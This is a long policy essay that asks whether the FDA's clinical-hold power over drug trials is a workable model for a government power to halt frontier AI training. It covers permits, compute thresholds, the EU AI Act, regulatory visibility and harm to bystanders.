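# Clinical holds and frontier AI training: where the analogy breaks down

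## What a clinical hold is and why it appeals as a model for AI

A clinical hold is an order from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that delays a proposed drug trial or suspends one under way. The order goes to the sponsor, the company or person responsible for the trial, and stays in force until the agency lifts it. The FDA issues hundreds of holds a year. Some last two or three months and others are never lifted, but many sponsors fix whatever the agency objected to and proceed.

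Clinical holds appeal to people who want governments to be able to stop the training of the most capable AI systems, because an agency already uses them often and with little drama. Drug companies and AI companies both build things whose effects nobody can fully predict, and both can do harm before their products go on sale. Whether these similarities justify a similar legal power over AI training depends on how a hold works, so the regulation is the place to start.

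### The grounds for a hold

The FDA wrote the clinical hold rule, section 312.42 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in 1987. The rule's preamble, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, reports that several commenters welcomed a written procedure, while a number of others objected to the proposed criteria. A hold suspends permission under an investigational new drug application (IND), the filing that must be in effect before anyone may give an unapproved drug to people in a US trial. One IND can cover several trials.

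Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), the FDA may hold a Phase 1 trial, the first and usually smallest test in people, on any of five grounds:

- The trial exposes or would expose its subjects to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".
- The investigators named in the IND lack the training and experience to run it.
- The investigator brochure, which tells the trial's doctors what is known about the drug, is misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete.
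- The IND does not contain enough information to assess the risks.
- The trial concerns a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and the sponsor has shut out men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring.

Under the fourth ground, the FDA only has to show that the sponsor has not supplied enough information to assess a drug's risks. It does not have to show that the drug is dangerous. *IND Application Procedures*, the agency's current guidance page, gives several examples, such as an impurity profile too poorly defined to assess or animal data too thin to support the proposed dose. It also lists design faults that are enough to justify a hold, such as a plan to dose every subject at the same time when the product has a high potential for an unpredictable acute reaction.

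Phases 2 and 3 are later, larger trials that test whether the drug works. All five grounds still apply, and the FDA may also stop a trial whose plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". Such a trial would expose people to risk without producing the knowledge it was meant to provide.

Trials without adequate controls can be put on hold for a longer list of reasons, some of which have little to do with the safety of the subjects. The FDA may hold such a trial because it is drawing patients away from a better-designed one, because there is not enough of the drug for both, or because the Commissioner finds that continuing would not be in the public interest. The regulation therefore already contains one broad public-interest ground, but it applies only to these trials.

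### From the telephone call to the letter

When a reviewer sees something worrying in a trial, the agency first tries to resolve it with the sponsor, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. The drug centre's internal manual, FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), requires a manager of at least team-leader rank to take part in that discussion. If the discussion fails, the director of the review division decides whether to impose a hold. Under the manual, the director cannot delegate this decision but does not have to refer it upward, so the person who stops a trial is normally a career official several levels below the head of the agency.

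The director may give the order by telephone. A written explanation must follow within 30 days, and under the manual it must give the specific reasons for the hold and the steps the sponsor must take. A trial can therefore stop on the day of the call, before the sponsor receives the full written explanation.

If the trial has not begun, nobody may receive the drug. If it is running, the sponsor may not recruit new subjects and give them the drug, and patients already in the study should stop taking it unless the FDA specifically permits them to continue for their own safety. The exception exists because withdrawing a treatment can hurt a patient who depends on it.

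To restart a trial, the sponsor sends a complete response, a submission that addresses every deficiency in the hold letter, and the FDA has 30 days to reply. If the FDA misses that deadline, the sponsor still has to wait until the agency says the trial may proceed. A new IND, by contrast, takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency objects. A sponsor who thinks the agency is wrong can ask it to reconsider. If every trial under an IND stays on hold for a year or more, the FDA may move the IND to inactive status.

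A full clinical hold stops every trial under an IND, while a partial hold stops one protocol, or part of one, and lets the rest continue. The FDA can also let current trials run but forbid additional ones until the sponsor corrects a deficiency. In January 2022 the FDA put a partial hold on studies that combined Gilead's cancer drug magrolimab with azacitidine, an established chemotherapy, and it lifted the hold that April, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023).

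Termination is a more serious step. Under section 312.44 of the same title, *Termination*, a sponsor whose IND the FDA terminates must end all trials under it and recall or otherwise dispose of the unused drug. The FDA imposes a hold first and explains it afterward, but it normally has to propose a termination in writing, allow 30 days for a correction or explanation, and offer a hearing if it rejects the reply. It can skip these steps only when continuing would present "an immediate and substantial danger to the health of individuals", and even then the sponsor can win reinstatement. In most cases, the regulation directs the agency to try informal talks or a hold first. Much of a hold's usefulness comes from being the lesser measure, because officials can act early and on thin evidence when they know they can reverse the decision.

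### How often the FDA uses it

Published counts of clinical holds disagree. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported in 2023 that the FDA's drug centre had imposed 380 holds in fiscal 2022, 259 full and 121 partial. That was the highest total in 12 years, up from 234 in 2018 and a low of 198 in 2012. But Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018) gave 360 for fiscal 2017, which is hard to reconcile with 234 a year later unless the two counts measure different things. The centre for biologics, which handles vaccines and gene therapies, imposed another 115 in calendar 2022.

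The Wall Street Journal got higher counts from agency data. Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023) gives the Journal's figures as an average of 664 halts a year from 2017 to 2021, and 747 in 2022 up to mid-December. The two centres' totals for 2022 add up to roughly 500. The exact level is therefore unreliable, though both series rose over the 2010s.

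The drug centre received 1,410 new INDs in fiscal 2013 and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold in the first 30 days. Manufacturing and product quality were the most common reasons, ahead of clinical and toxicology concerns, and more than half of the held INDs became active within a year. Cancer drugs look similar. An FDA analysis summarised by Awesome Capital (2024), a blog, found 75 holds among 956 products whose sponsors applied between 2014 and 2017. Two thirds of those holds came before Phase 1 had begun, when no patient had yet taken the drug. This matters for the comparison with AI because people tend to picture a hold as an emergency brake, which it only sometimes is.

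The rate of holds also depends on how the agency works. At the biologics centre, holds fell from 26% of INDs in fiscal 2021 to 22%, 13% and then 8.4% by the third quarter of fiscal 2024. RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024) reports that Christopher Joneckis, an official at the centre, attributed the fall to earlier meetings with sponsors, new internal procedures and staff training. Since drugs did not become three times safer in three years, much of the earlier rate must have reflected poor communication and missing paperwork.

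More recent evidence is indirect. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 counts 239 sponsor responses to holds, down from 344 in fiscal 2022. One hold can draw several responses or none, so these figures don't measure holds directly, but the drop is consistent with a decline. FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts* lists 1,960 new INDs at the drug centre in 2025, and its *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic INDs with Activity* lists 15,124 INDs with some activity that year. A few hundred holds a year therefore affect a small share of American drug research.

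Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA associate commissioner, complained to Pink Sheet that the agency raises questions on the 29th day of its 30-day window and that after several rounds "some trials never go off clinical hold". Some observers suspect that the agency uses holds to get more time than its short statutory deadline allows. Peter Marks, then head of the FDA's biologics centre, blamed inexperienced sponsors and incomplete applications, but conceded that workload played a part. The two accounts are compatible, because an agency that can stop work until it gets more information will sometimes do so when it has too few staff to review what was submitted. A regulator of AI training with the same power would face the same temptation.

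### One hold in detail

REGENXBIO (2026), a gene-therapy company, announced on 28 January 2026 that the FDA had put two of its treatments on hold: RGX-111, for Hurler syndrome, and RGX-121, for Hunter syndrome. In both of these rare inherited diseases, children lack an enzyme and can suffer progressive brain damage. Each treatment uses a modified virus to carry a working gene into the central nervous system and is meant to be given once.

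The trigger was a tumour that a routine brain scan found in a five-year-old who had no symptoms and had received RGX-111 four years earlier. Surgeons removed it, and a preliminary genetic analysis found that DNA from the viral carrier had inserted itself into the child's genome, which was associated with overactivity of PLAG1, a gene that can promote cancer. This finding points towards the treatment as the cause but, as the company stressed, does not establish causation. The company knew of no tumour in the nine other participants who had received RGX-111.

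None had appeared in the 32 participants treated with RGX-121 either, but the FDA stopped that programme too, citing similarities in the products and study populations and a shared risk. Curran Simpson, the chief executive, said he was surprised, that these were separate therapies, and that delay meant continued decline for boys with Hunter syndrome. The company had not yet received the full hold letter when it made the announcement.

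The hold came less than two weeks before an approval decision was due on RGX-121, and Regenxbio's shares fell 32% before the market opened, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA puts clinical hold on Regenxbio gene therapies weeks before approval ruling*. By 10 February the FDA had declined to approve the therapy, BioWorld reported.

The hold also led the company to add spinal scans to its monitoring. In August, REGENXBIO (2026) disclosed small nodules or cysts in five participants who had received RGX-121 three to six years before, and the FDA responded with a hold on RGX-121. None of the five had symptoms, and radiologists thought the findings were probably benign. Doctors do not normally scan the spines of children with this disease, so nobody knows how common such growths are in untreated children. The suspicion behind the first hold led to a search that found something neither the company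 nor the FDA had known about, though the findings do not prove that the FDA was right in January.

These details come from the company, since the public usually learns about individual holds through sponsors' disclosures. Even so, the case shows most of what people admire in clinical holds. The agency acted days before a commercial milestone, on the basis of one patient and an unproven cause, and it extended the hold to a sister product because the two were similar. But the hold could protect only children who had not yet received a dose, because a one-time gene therapy cannot be stopped once it has been given.

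Sponsors can challenge a hold in court. The same company sued the FDA in November 2019 over earlier holds on an eye treatment, one partial and one full, and claimed that the agency had given neither advance warning nor a reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold in January 2020. Other holds end without a lawsuit. BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'* reports that Biomea Fusion's diabetes studies were placed on full hold in June 2024 and resumed that September, after a safety review found no confirmed case of serious liver injury.

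### How a frontier model comes into being

An AI version of the hold would interrupt training, which looks quite different from a clinical trial. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. They begin with a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are random at first, so the network is useless.

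The first and longest stage is usually pretraining. The developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and trains it to predict each token from the ones before. If the network gave the correct token a probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Software averages the penalty over a batch of text, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce it, and changes all the weights slightly in those directions. Thousands of chips repeat this step for weeks or months. The network learns grammar, chemistry and computer code without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict the next token.

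In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug or proving a theorem, and a scoring system or a human judge grades the attempts. The software then adjusts the weights to make the kinds of behaviour that scored well more likely. Much of a current model's skill at long, practical work comes from this stage, and a developer can repeat it many times, including after a release. "Training run" here means all the computation from pretraining through later reinforcement learning.

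During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Chips fail often enough that a long run needs a recent checkpoint to resume from. Each checkpoint is also a working model that anyone with the file and enough computing power can run. Developers run checkpoints to test them, and increasingly to do work inside the company, well before any public release. The process therefore has no clear equivalent of the first dose given to the first patient.

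### The "FDA for AI"

The FDA was first invoked in AI policy as a model for safety review before deployment, not for clinical holds. In May 2023 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI systems should pass a safety review like the FDA's before companies deploy them widely. Others took up the phrase "an FDA for AI", nearly always to mean this kind of review.

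The comparison with the FDA reached the White House three years later, in early May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, applied it to a framework that the administration was drafting. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the leaked draft was voluntary and would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch. One clause said that it did not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. President Trump still called off the signing on 21 May, saying that the order "could have been a blocker" and that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China (Görgen, 2026).

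He signed an order on 2 June that, according to MeriTalk, tells agencies to develop a framework under which developers may give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. It too states that it authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Developers could therefore decline to take part, whereas drug companies cannot opt out of FDA oversight.

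Görgen objects to the comparison on institutional grounds. Congress created the FDA, the agency makes its rules in public, and companies can challenge its decisions in court, whereas the draft order gave classified evaluations to the National Security Agency. That is a fair criticism of the draft, but it leaves open whether a properly constituted civilian regulator could do for AI what the FDA does for drugs, and in particular whether it could usefully halt a model still in development.

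Most of these proposals do not address that question, because they concern approval before release. Marcus's review would precede wide deployment, and the June order covers access before a model goes to outside partners. Even a House bill that would make government review compulsory ties it to deployment. Their counterpart in drug law is the decision whether a company may sell a finished product. A hold applies earlier, during development, when there is no finished product and may never be one.

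This makes the hold the more interesting precedent for anyone worried about AI systems before their release. If a model can cause harm while its developer is training it or using it internally, a review just before launch comes too late, and a government would need a training halt, an order to stop the training itself. The hold seems to prove that an agency can use this kind of power over a large commercial industry for decades, through both full and partial holds, without destroying the industry.

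### The argument in six premises

The case for a similar power over frontier AI training is an argument by analogy. Clinical holds protect people from dangerous drug research with tolerable drawbacks. Frontier AI training is also potentially dangerous research, so a similar power to halt it would protect people with tolerable drawbacks too. This conclusion follows only if training shares the features that make a hold work, of which there are at least six. A legislature could create some of these features by passing a law, but others depend on the technology or on what competitors do.

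1. There is a permit to suspend. A sponsor needs an IND in effect before it may dose anyone, so a hold withdraws a permission that the sponsor had to seek in the first place.
2. Those at risk are identifiable. The company in the January case knew how many participants had received each therapy, and could call them in for further scans.
3. Stopping the activity removes the danger. A drug that stays in the freezer harms nobody, though the gene-therapy case shows that this protects future subjects better than past ones.
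4. Others who continue do not undo the protection. If a competitor goes on testing its own drug, the people in the halted trial are no worse off for it.
5. Evidence can show when to stop. A tumour on a brain scan is a definite finding, and doctors can investigate whether the treatment caused it.
6. Evidence can show when to resume. The hold letter names the deficiencies, the sponsor answers them, and a reviewer can check the answers against data before another patient receives a dose.

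## The permit that a hold suspends

For drugs, a hold suspends the investigational new drug application (IND). According to *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), part of the government's online drug rules (eCFR), an IND exempts an experimental drug from the usual requirement of approval before marketing, so that a company can lawfully ship it to the doctors running a trial.

Companies need no such permission to train an AI model in the United States. In *Certified Safe*, a proposal for federal certification of AI models, Salvador (2024) observed that any American firm could legally train a model of any size, at any time and at any level of risk. The June 2026 order did not change this, because it disclaims mandatory licensing. The first premise is therefore false today. It is one of the easier premises to make true, since Congress could create a permit by law, but it would have to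 decide what the permit covers, which is harder for AI than for drugs.

### What the FDA learns before the first dose

An investigational new drug application (IND) normally takes effect if the FDA does not object within 30 days, though the agency can clear it sooner. The one exception is for emergency drug trials on patients who cannot give consent, which need the FDA's written authorisation. The 30-day default is therefore a policy choice, and drug law already contains a stricter alternative.

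Reviewers get a detailed file before anyone takes the drug. The protocol for each planned study gives the number of subjects, the reasons for excluding people, the dose and duration, and the measurements doctors will take to catch harm early. The sponsor must supply the animal and laboratory data that led it to conclude the trial is reasonably safe, and the names and qualifications of the people who reached that conclusion. It must also list the investigators, with their CVs, and the hospitals or clinics where they will work. If another country has withdrawn the drug for safety reasons, the sponsor must disclose that, and the FDA can ask for any other relevant information.

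Without this duty to file, a regulator could not order a hold for missing information, because the sponsor would not have been required to provide any. A regulator with no permit system would have to find out that a training run existed, work out what was dangerous about it and then justify an order to stop it.

The sponsor still has duties after the trial starts. It must report a serious and unexpected suspected reaction to the FDA, and to every investigator using the drug, within 15 calendar days of determining that the event qualifies. If an unexpected reaction kills someone or puts them at immediate risk of death, the deadline is 7 calendar days after the sponsor first receives the information. The shorter deadline leaves less room for delay because it does not depend on when the sponsor decides that the event qualifies.

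A single case can require a report if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, as some liver injuries are. If the disease itself often causes the same problem, the sponsor has to compare treated patients with a control group. Worrying findings from animal or test-tube studies also require a report, whoever ran the studies. A sponsor can file a report and still deny that its drug was responsible.

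To raise the dose or add a new study, the sponsor amends the IND. It can go ahead without another 30-day wait once it has sent the amendment to the FDA and an ethics board has approved the change. In 1987, companies asked for 48 hours' notice of any safety hold and longer notice of others. The FDA refused, partly because its reviewers had so little time before studies began and sponsors could alter them so easily afterwards. The agency can let sponsors start and change trials this easily because it can stop them quickly.

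A company does not need an IND for drugs meant only for test tubes or laboratory animals, provided that it follows the shipping requirements. It can therefore invent a molecule and study it for years before it needs an IND. A training permit would apply much earlier, to the making of the model itself, so it would go further than the drug law it was based on. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a model can be used or stolen as soon as its weights exist.

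### The conditions for approval regulation

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) is the fullest treatment of whether the FDA's approach fits AI. It uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a company must test its product before going further, and a regulator decides from the results whether it may. A company produces good data because it needs the regulator's approval, and it behaves well because it will need approval again for its next product.

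Carpenter and Ezell's account of when such a system works comes down to five conditions:

- The regulator can identify the product. In drug law this is the molecule, even more than the company.
- The regulator can identify the companies doing the regulated work.
- Researchers have methods for measuring the risks, as they do for liver damage from drugs.
- The regulator can observe both the development of the product and the testing.
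- The regulator can enforce its rules, including against people who try to work outside them.

They conclude that frontier AI may not yet meet these conditions, for two main reasons. Rigorous testing and restrictions on development are hard to enforce. Perhaps most important, they say, AI evaluators have no established indicators of catastrophic risk, whereas drug regulators work with large samples and well-defined risks.

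Carpenter and Ezell say their argument is not an impossibility result, because new policies or changes in the industry could supply what is missing. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let the government remove products from the market but gave it no veto over new therapeutic drugs. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and began requiring proof that they work in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell also note that if learning about AI is this slow, the worst harms might arrive before regulators know enough to prevent them.

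Their main worry about evidence applies less to a hold than to full approval. The FDA does not need proof from thousands of patients to let a Phase 1 trial begin, because it is only judging whether the first few dozen people face an unreasonable risk. A training permit could require less evidence than a licence to release a model. But the regulator would still have to know which companies to watch and what it was permitting.

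The companies are fairly easy to identify for now. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) counts only a handful of developers of the most advanced models. Carpenter and Ezell think rising training costs could keep the number small, although more efficient methods could let in smaller organisations with less capacity to comply. They also point out that regulators know little about the inner workings of the AI industry, partly because nobody has regulated it. Regulated companies set up compliance departments, which produce records and explain the business to officials. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no similar workforce exists for frontier AI.

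### What counts as one training run

A molecule makes a good regulatory unit because the FDA can use it to determine when a company needs a new permission. Reviewers can also pool evidence, because thousands of patients who took the same molecule are comparable. Carpenter and Ezell note that the law helped create this unit through categories such as "investigational new drug". A legislature could also define a unit for AI, but an AI model changes more easily than a molecule.

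Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations on pretraining one model. It then trains three copies of the pretrained model with reinforcement learning, one each for programming, biology and office work, using 10²⁵ operations per copy. Meanwhile, it spends another 2 × 10²⁴ operations on distillation, which here means training a much smaller model to imitate the answers of an early programming checkpoint. Its engineers also connect that checkpoint to a web browser and a store of notes, which lets it work unattended for hours without any change to its weights.

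Halfway through the programming branch, tests show that the model has become alarmingly good at breaking into computers. The regulator orders the developer to halt "the run". The order could mean at least three things:

| Work under way | Stop the programming job | Stop all training that starts from the pretrained weights | Stop all training connected with the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
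| Programming branch | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Biology and office branches | Continue | Stop | Stop |
| Distilled model | Continues | Continues, if its weights started out random | Stops |
| Tool-using setup | Continues | Continues | Continues, because no weights change |

The narrowest order, which resembles a partial hold on one protocol, is appropriate if the model learned its hacking skills from the programming tasks. If most of the skill came from pretraining, the other branches have it too. The regulator may not know which is true when it has to act, so a sensible one would probably start with a broad order and narrow it as the developer supplied evidence.

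Even the broadest of the three orders does not cover the tool-using setup. This is a serious gap because new ways of using a model can make it more capable without further training. Salvador gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers), which improved every sufficiently capable model almost at once. To stop the tool-using setup, a government would need power over internal use as well as training.

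European regulators have already had to decide what counts as one model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that any later development by the original company, before or after release, is part of the same model. Under that approach, all three branches in the example count as one model, so a halt would have a clear and fairly wide scope.

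An outside company that modifies someone else's model, by contrast, becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. In the example, a third of the pretraining computation is about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so an outside company could repeat the whole biology branch without reaching the threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on a law blog, objects that institutions have quickly and materially changed what a model can do with far less computation than that. It also reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

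The unit can still be defined, but these difficulties suggest that a definition alone will not be enough. The FDA avoids much of the problem by making sponsors file each protocol separately. When it imposes a hold, it has to specify which studies the hold covers, and it can limit the order to a single unqualified investigator. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to register the pretraining run and then file an amendment before starting each new branch or distilled model. A hold order could then name particular jobs, which would avoid disputes over what "the run" meant.

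### A permit for training

Salvador's proposal is the closest in this literature to an IND for AI. It would create a Federal AI Administration in the Department of Energy, and it draws mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A company planning to use more than 10²⁶ operations on a model would report this to the agency and apply for a training authorisation.

The application would describe the model's design and training data, the computation planned for each stage, the security of the data centres, and the safety measures in force during training. Most importantly, it would include predictions of the model's test scores at successive checkpoints, each with a margin of error. A board that included independent experts would examine the application, and training could not start until the agency approved it. Unlike a sponsor with an IND, the developer could not proceed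 just because 30 days had passed.

During training, the developer would test each checkpoint and compare the results with its predictions. If the results fell outside the predicted margins, the developer would have to revise its forecasts, and the agency could require stronger safety and security measures. In extreme cases the board could force a pause. Salvador's example is a model that matches the world's best a third of the way through training and seems likely to improve much further. The board could also pause a run if the revised forecasts would probably not have won authorisation.

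Any training halt would need a justification for stopping a model that has not yet hurt anyone, and this design offers one. The regulator could point out that the developer's own forecast had failed and that the approved safety measures depended on it, without having to prove that the model was dangerous. Developers would also have a reason to forecast honestly, because predicting too high would commit them to expensive precautions and predicting too low would risk a pause.

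The scheme depends on predictions that developers may not be able to make. They can estimate a model's average error fairly well from its size and the computation they plan to use, but Salvador concedes that the available methods may miss skills that appear suddenly. The agency might accept wide margins for a very novel model, which would then trigger a review only if its results were far from the prediction. This could make the check weakest for very novel models, which need it most.

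The proposal also reflects how companies worked in 2024. Salvador assumed that a developer released a new generation every year or two and that pretraining used the vast majority of the computation. Salvador's authorisation also covers later training, but the more of a model's ability comes from repeated rounds of reinforcement learning, the more the agency would depend on amendments. It would then have to choose between two approaches. It could follow the FDA, which lets most changes go ahead once the company has filed them and an ethics board has agreed, or it could require a new approval for each branch, which could delay a developer several times a year.

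### Thresholds based on computation

A permit system needs a rule about who has to apply, and most proposals use the amount of computation in training. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed for pretraining as

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

A model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it knows in advance whether it will cross a threshold. This is the best argument for such thresholds, because almost any other measure of risk requires testing a finished model. Computation is also easy to count and tends to rise with capability.

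Thresholds also exempt nearly everyone else. The European Commission estimated in 2024 that training at 10²⁵ operations cost tens of millions of euros, more than university groups and most start-ups can afford. Salvador's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, taken from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, was higher than any model had reached when the proposal appeared.

The main argument against compute thresholds is that a fixed number means less every year. Salvador compares Gopher, the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion weights, with Mistral-7B, a late-2023 model with 7 billion. The smaller model scored higher on a widely used multiple-choice test. As methods improve, models will need less computation to reach a dangerous level of skill, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Salvador considers this one of the deepest problems with the scheme.

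The compute total also depends on which training the regulator counts. In the worked example, each branch has used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, including its share of pretraining, which is just below 10²⁶. All the training together comes to 1.12 × 10²⁶, just above it. If the regulator counts only the distilled model's own training, that model falls below even the European threshold. A developer could arrange its work to stay under the limit, or could cross it without having built anything more dangerous than a developer that stayed under it.

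A threshold can still be useful if it only decides who has to file. It doesn't have to measure danger precisely, because the regulator can review each file and let harmless projects proceed. Salvador would let the agency apply the threshold flexibly and include smaller models with unusual designs. The European Commission can update its own threshold, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the 10²⁵ figure as under review.

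### What Europe requires before or during training

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a training permit than American law does, but it requires only notification. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold for a model with "systemic risk", or of learning that the model will meet it. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be in this category. Developers normally plan their computation in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training begins.

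The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. If the developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model once it finds out.

Under Article 52, a developer can continue training after sending its notice, without waiting for an answer, and does not have to submit anything like the safety data in an IND before it starts. Europe therefore already has the register that a permit system would need and a rough definition of what counts as a model, but training does not depend on permission. Adding a waiting period would take little new text but would be a large change in practice, because the Commission would have to decide within a few weeks whether a run was safe enough to begin.

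### How much a regulator could see

People who favour regulating training often reply that large runs are easier to spot than most clinical trials. A Phase 1 trial may involve 20 people at one clinic. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, in a building that uses a great deal of electricity. Carpenter and Ezell agree that companies selling computing power could notice runs of this size even if the developer did not disclose them. Salvador rates secret training above the threshold as a "shallow" problem, meaning fairly easy to solve.

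The reply is mostly right about the existence of large runs, but it is partly out of date. Some of Salvador's confidence came from the same 2023 executive order, which required companies to report computing clusters above a certain size, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Congress could restore the requirement, and Salvador also suggests inspecting data centres and making cloud companies verify their customers. Customer verification would help to catch a developer that split a model's training between two cloud companies. It would help less with a developer that owned its data centres, because no outside supplier would see the training.

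Drug trials are visible for a different reason. Carpenter and Ezell point out that hospitals, ethics boards, funders and statisticians all know about a trial, and many of them have their own professional duties. They can see what the researchers are doing, whereas a data centre's electricity bill shows only that something is going on.

Computing records can show how many chips ran, for how long and for which customer, but they can't by themselves show what a model learned, what data the developer used or whether a checkpoint has acquired a dangerous skill. The same chips might be pretraining one large model, running hundreds of small experiments or answering customers' questions, and telling these apart takes more detailed monitoring than a bill provides. Small jobs are even harder to identify. In the worked example, the distilled model used a fortieth as much computation as pretraining,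 and the tool-using setup involved no training.

Even a regulator that knows about a piece of work may not get the information it wants. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. Companies may also deceive a regulator about work it can see. Salvador recalls that Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with devices that lowered emissions during laboratory tests, and misled regulators until an employee ignored his supervisors' instructions and told them the truth. An AI regulator would need its own access to checkpoints and test results, and employees who report false filings would need protection.

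## Who is at risk: trial subjects and the public

A permit system for AI training would also need a rule about whose safety counts. Drug law's rule is narrow, because the main ground for a clinical hold, an "unreasonable and significant risk", concerns only the people enrolled in the trial. People who worry about frontier AI mostly worry about bystanders, whom the research endangers although they take no part in it. The patients of a hospital that criminals attack with an AI's help would be bystanders in this sense.

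The FDA deliberately focused on individuals when it set the test for its most drastic power, the immediate termination of an IND. A draft of the 1987 rules would have let the agency use this power if a trial presented a significant danger to the public health. One commenter proposed a test based on danger to individuals, and the FDA adopted a version of it because it thought immediate termination should "focus more directly on the health of individuals".

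FDA's *Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* also bases the hold on the risk to subjects when a doctor running a trial commits serious violations or submits false information.

### What enrolled subjects make possible

The plan for a Phase 1 trial sets a maximum number of subjects. Under the drug rules in the eCFR, investigators may give the drug only to people under their own supervision or that of a colleague who answers to them. The sponsor can therefore set an upper limit, before the first dose, on the number of people the drug could directly injure.

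Each of these people must also give informed consent. For everyone in the trial, including the control group, the investigator must keep a case history that documents this consent and records what happened to the person. If something serious goes wrong, the investigator must normally tell the sponsor immediately, even if the drug seems unrelated. A sponsor that concludes its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk must stop the affected studies within five working days, without waiting for the FDA to order a hold.

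Patients in trials often have a chance to benefit from the drug they are testing, while healthy volunteers usually take part for money or out of altruism. UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability* mentions a malaria study that paid $2,300 for about 40 days of observation, which included exposure to malaria and an experimental drug. Even these volunteers get something in return for the risk, and they can refuse to take part.

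Much of the evidence for a hold depends on this arrangement. Reviewers need to know how many people took the drug, because three liver injuries are more worrying among 40 subjects than among 40,000. They also need someone to examine the subjects.

In *Beyond Human Subjects*, the bioethicist Kimmelman (2012) calls the thinking behind these rules a "refereed transaction model". The investigator and the volunteer make a kind of private deal, and an ethics board referees it because the investigator knows more and has divided loyalties. Kimmelman traces the model to scandals in which scientists abused the subjects themselves, such as the Nazi doctors' experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study. He argues that the model is poor at handling externalities, the effects of a deal on people outside it.

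Frontier training fits this model badly. A developer makes deals with investors, chip suppliers and customers, but none of them is in the position of a trial subject, and most of the people who might be hurt are not party to any of these deals.

### The exclusion of long-range effects

An ethics board, formally called an institutional review board, must approve a trial before it starts. For research that the US health department conducts or funds, the board must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the expected knowledge (45 CFR 46.111(a)(2)). Under the same rule, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

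The FDA's own rules contain the same exclusion, in section 56.111(a)(2) of title 21 (eCFR, *IRB Functions and Operations*), and the FDA has described its criteria for approving research as identical to the health department's. The clause binds ethics boards, not the officials who impose holds. But those officials have to point to a risk to subjects, so their main ground for a hold usually doesn't cover distant effects on the public either.

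The exclusion exists for a good reason. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by SACHRP, an advisory committee to the health department, describes a hypothetical study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. Publication could stigmatise the families, so a board should consider how the researchers will present their results. The findings might also lead legislators to put such families under surveillance, but the committee would leave that possibility out of the board's review because it depends on what other people later decide. Without some such limit, a board could block research because its members disliked the policies it might inspire.

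SACHRP uses the term "causal proximity" for how directly and immediately a harm results from the research. In another of its examples, a trial subject catches an infection in the study and passes it to a relative. The relative's illness is close enough to count as a harm from the research. If the relative then has a toxic reaction to an unusual treatment for that illness, the reaction is too remote, because the treatment caused it.

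By this standard, much of what people fear from AI lies outside ordinary research review. If a developer releases a model and a criminal uses it to attack a hospital, the harm depends on the decision to release it and the criminal's choice. Job losses, automated propaganda and a dangerous concentration of power are even more remote. An ethics board following the rule would have to ignore all of these harms, however likely or severe they seemed.

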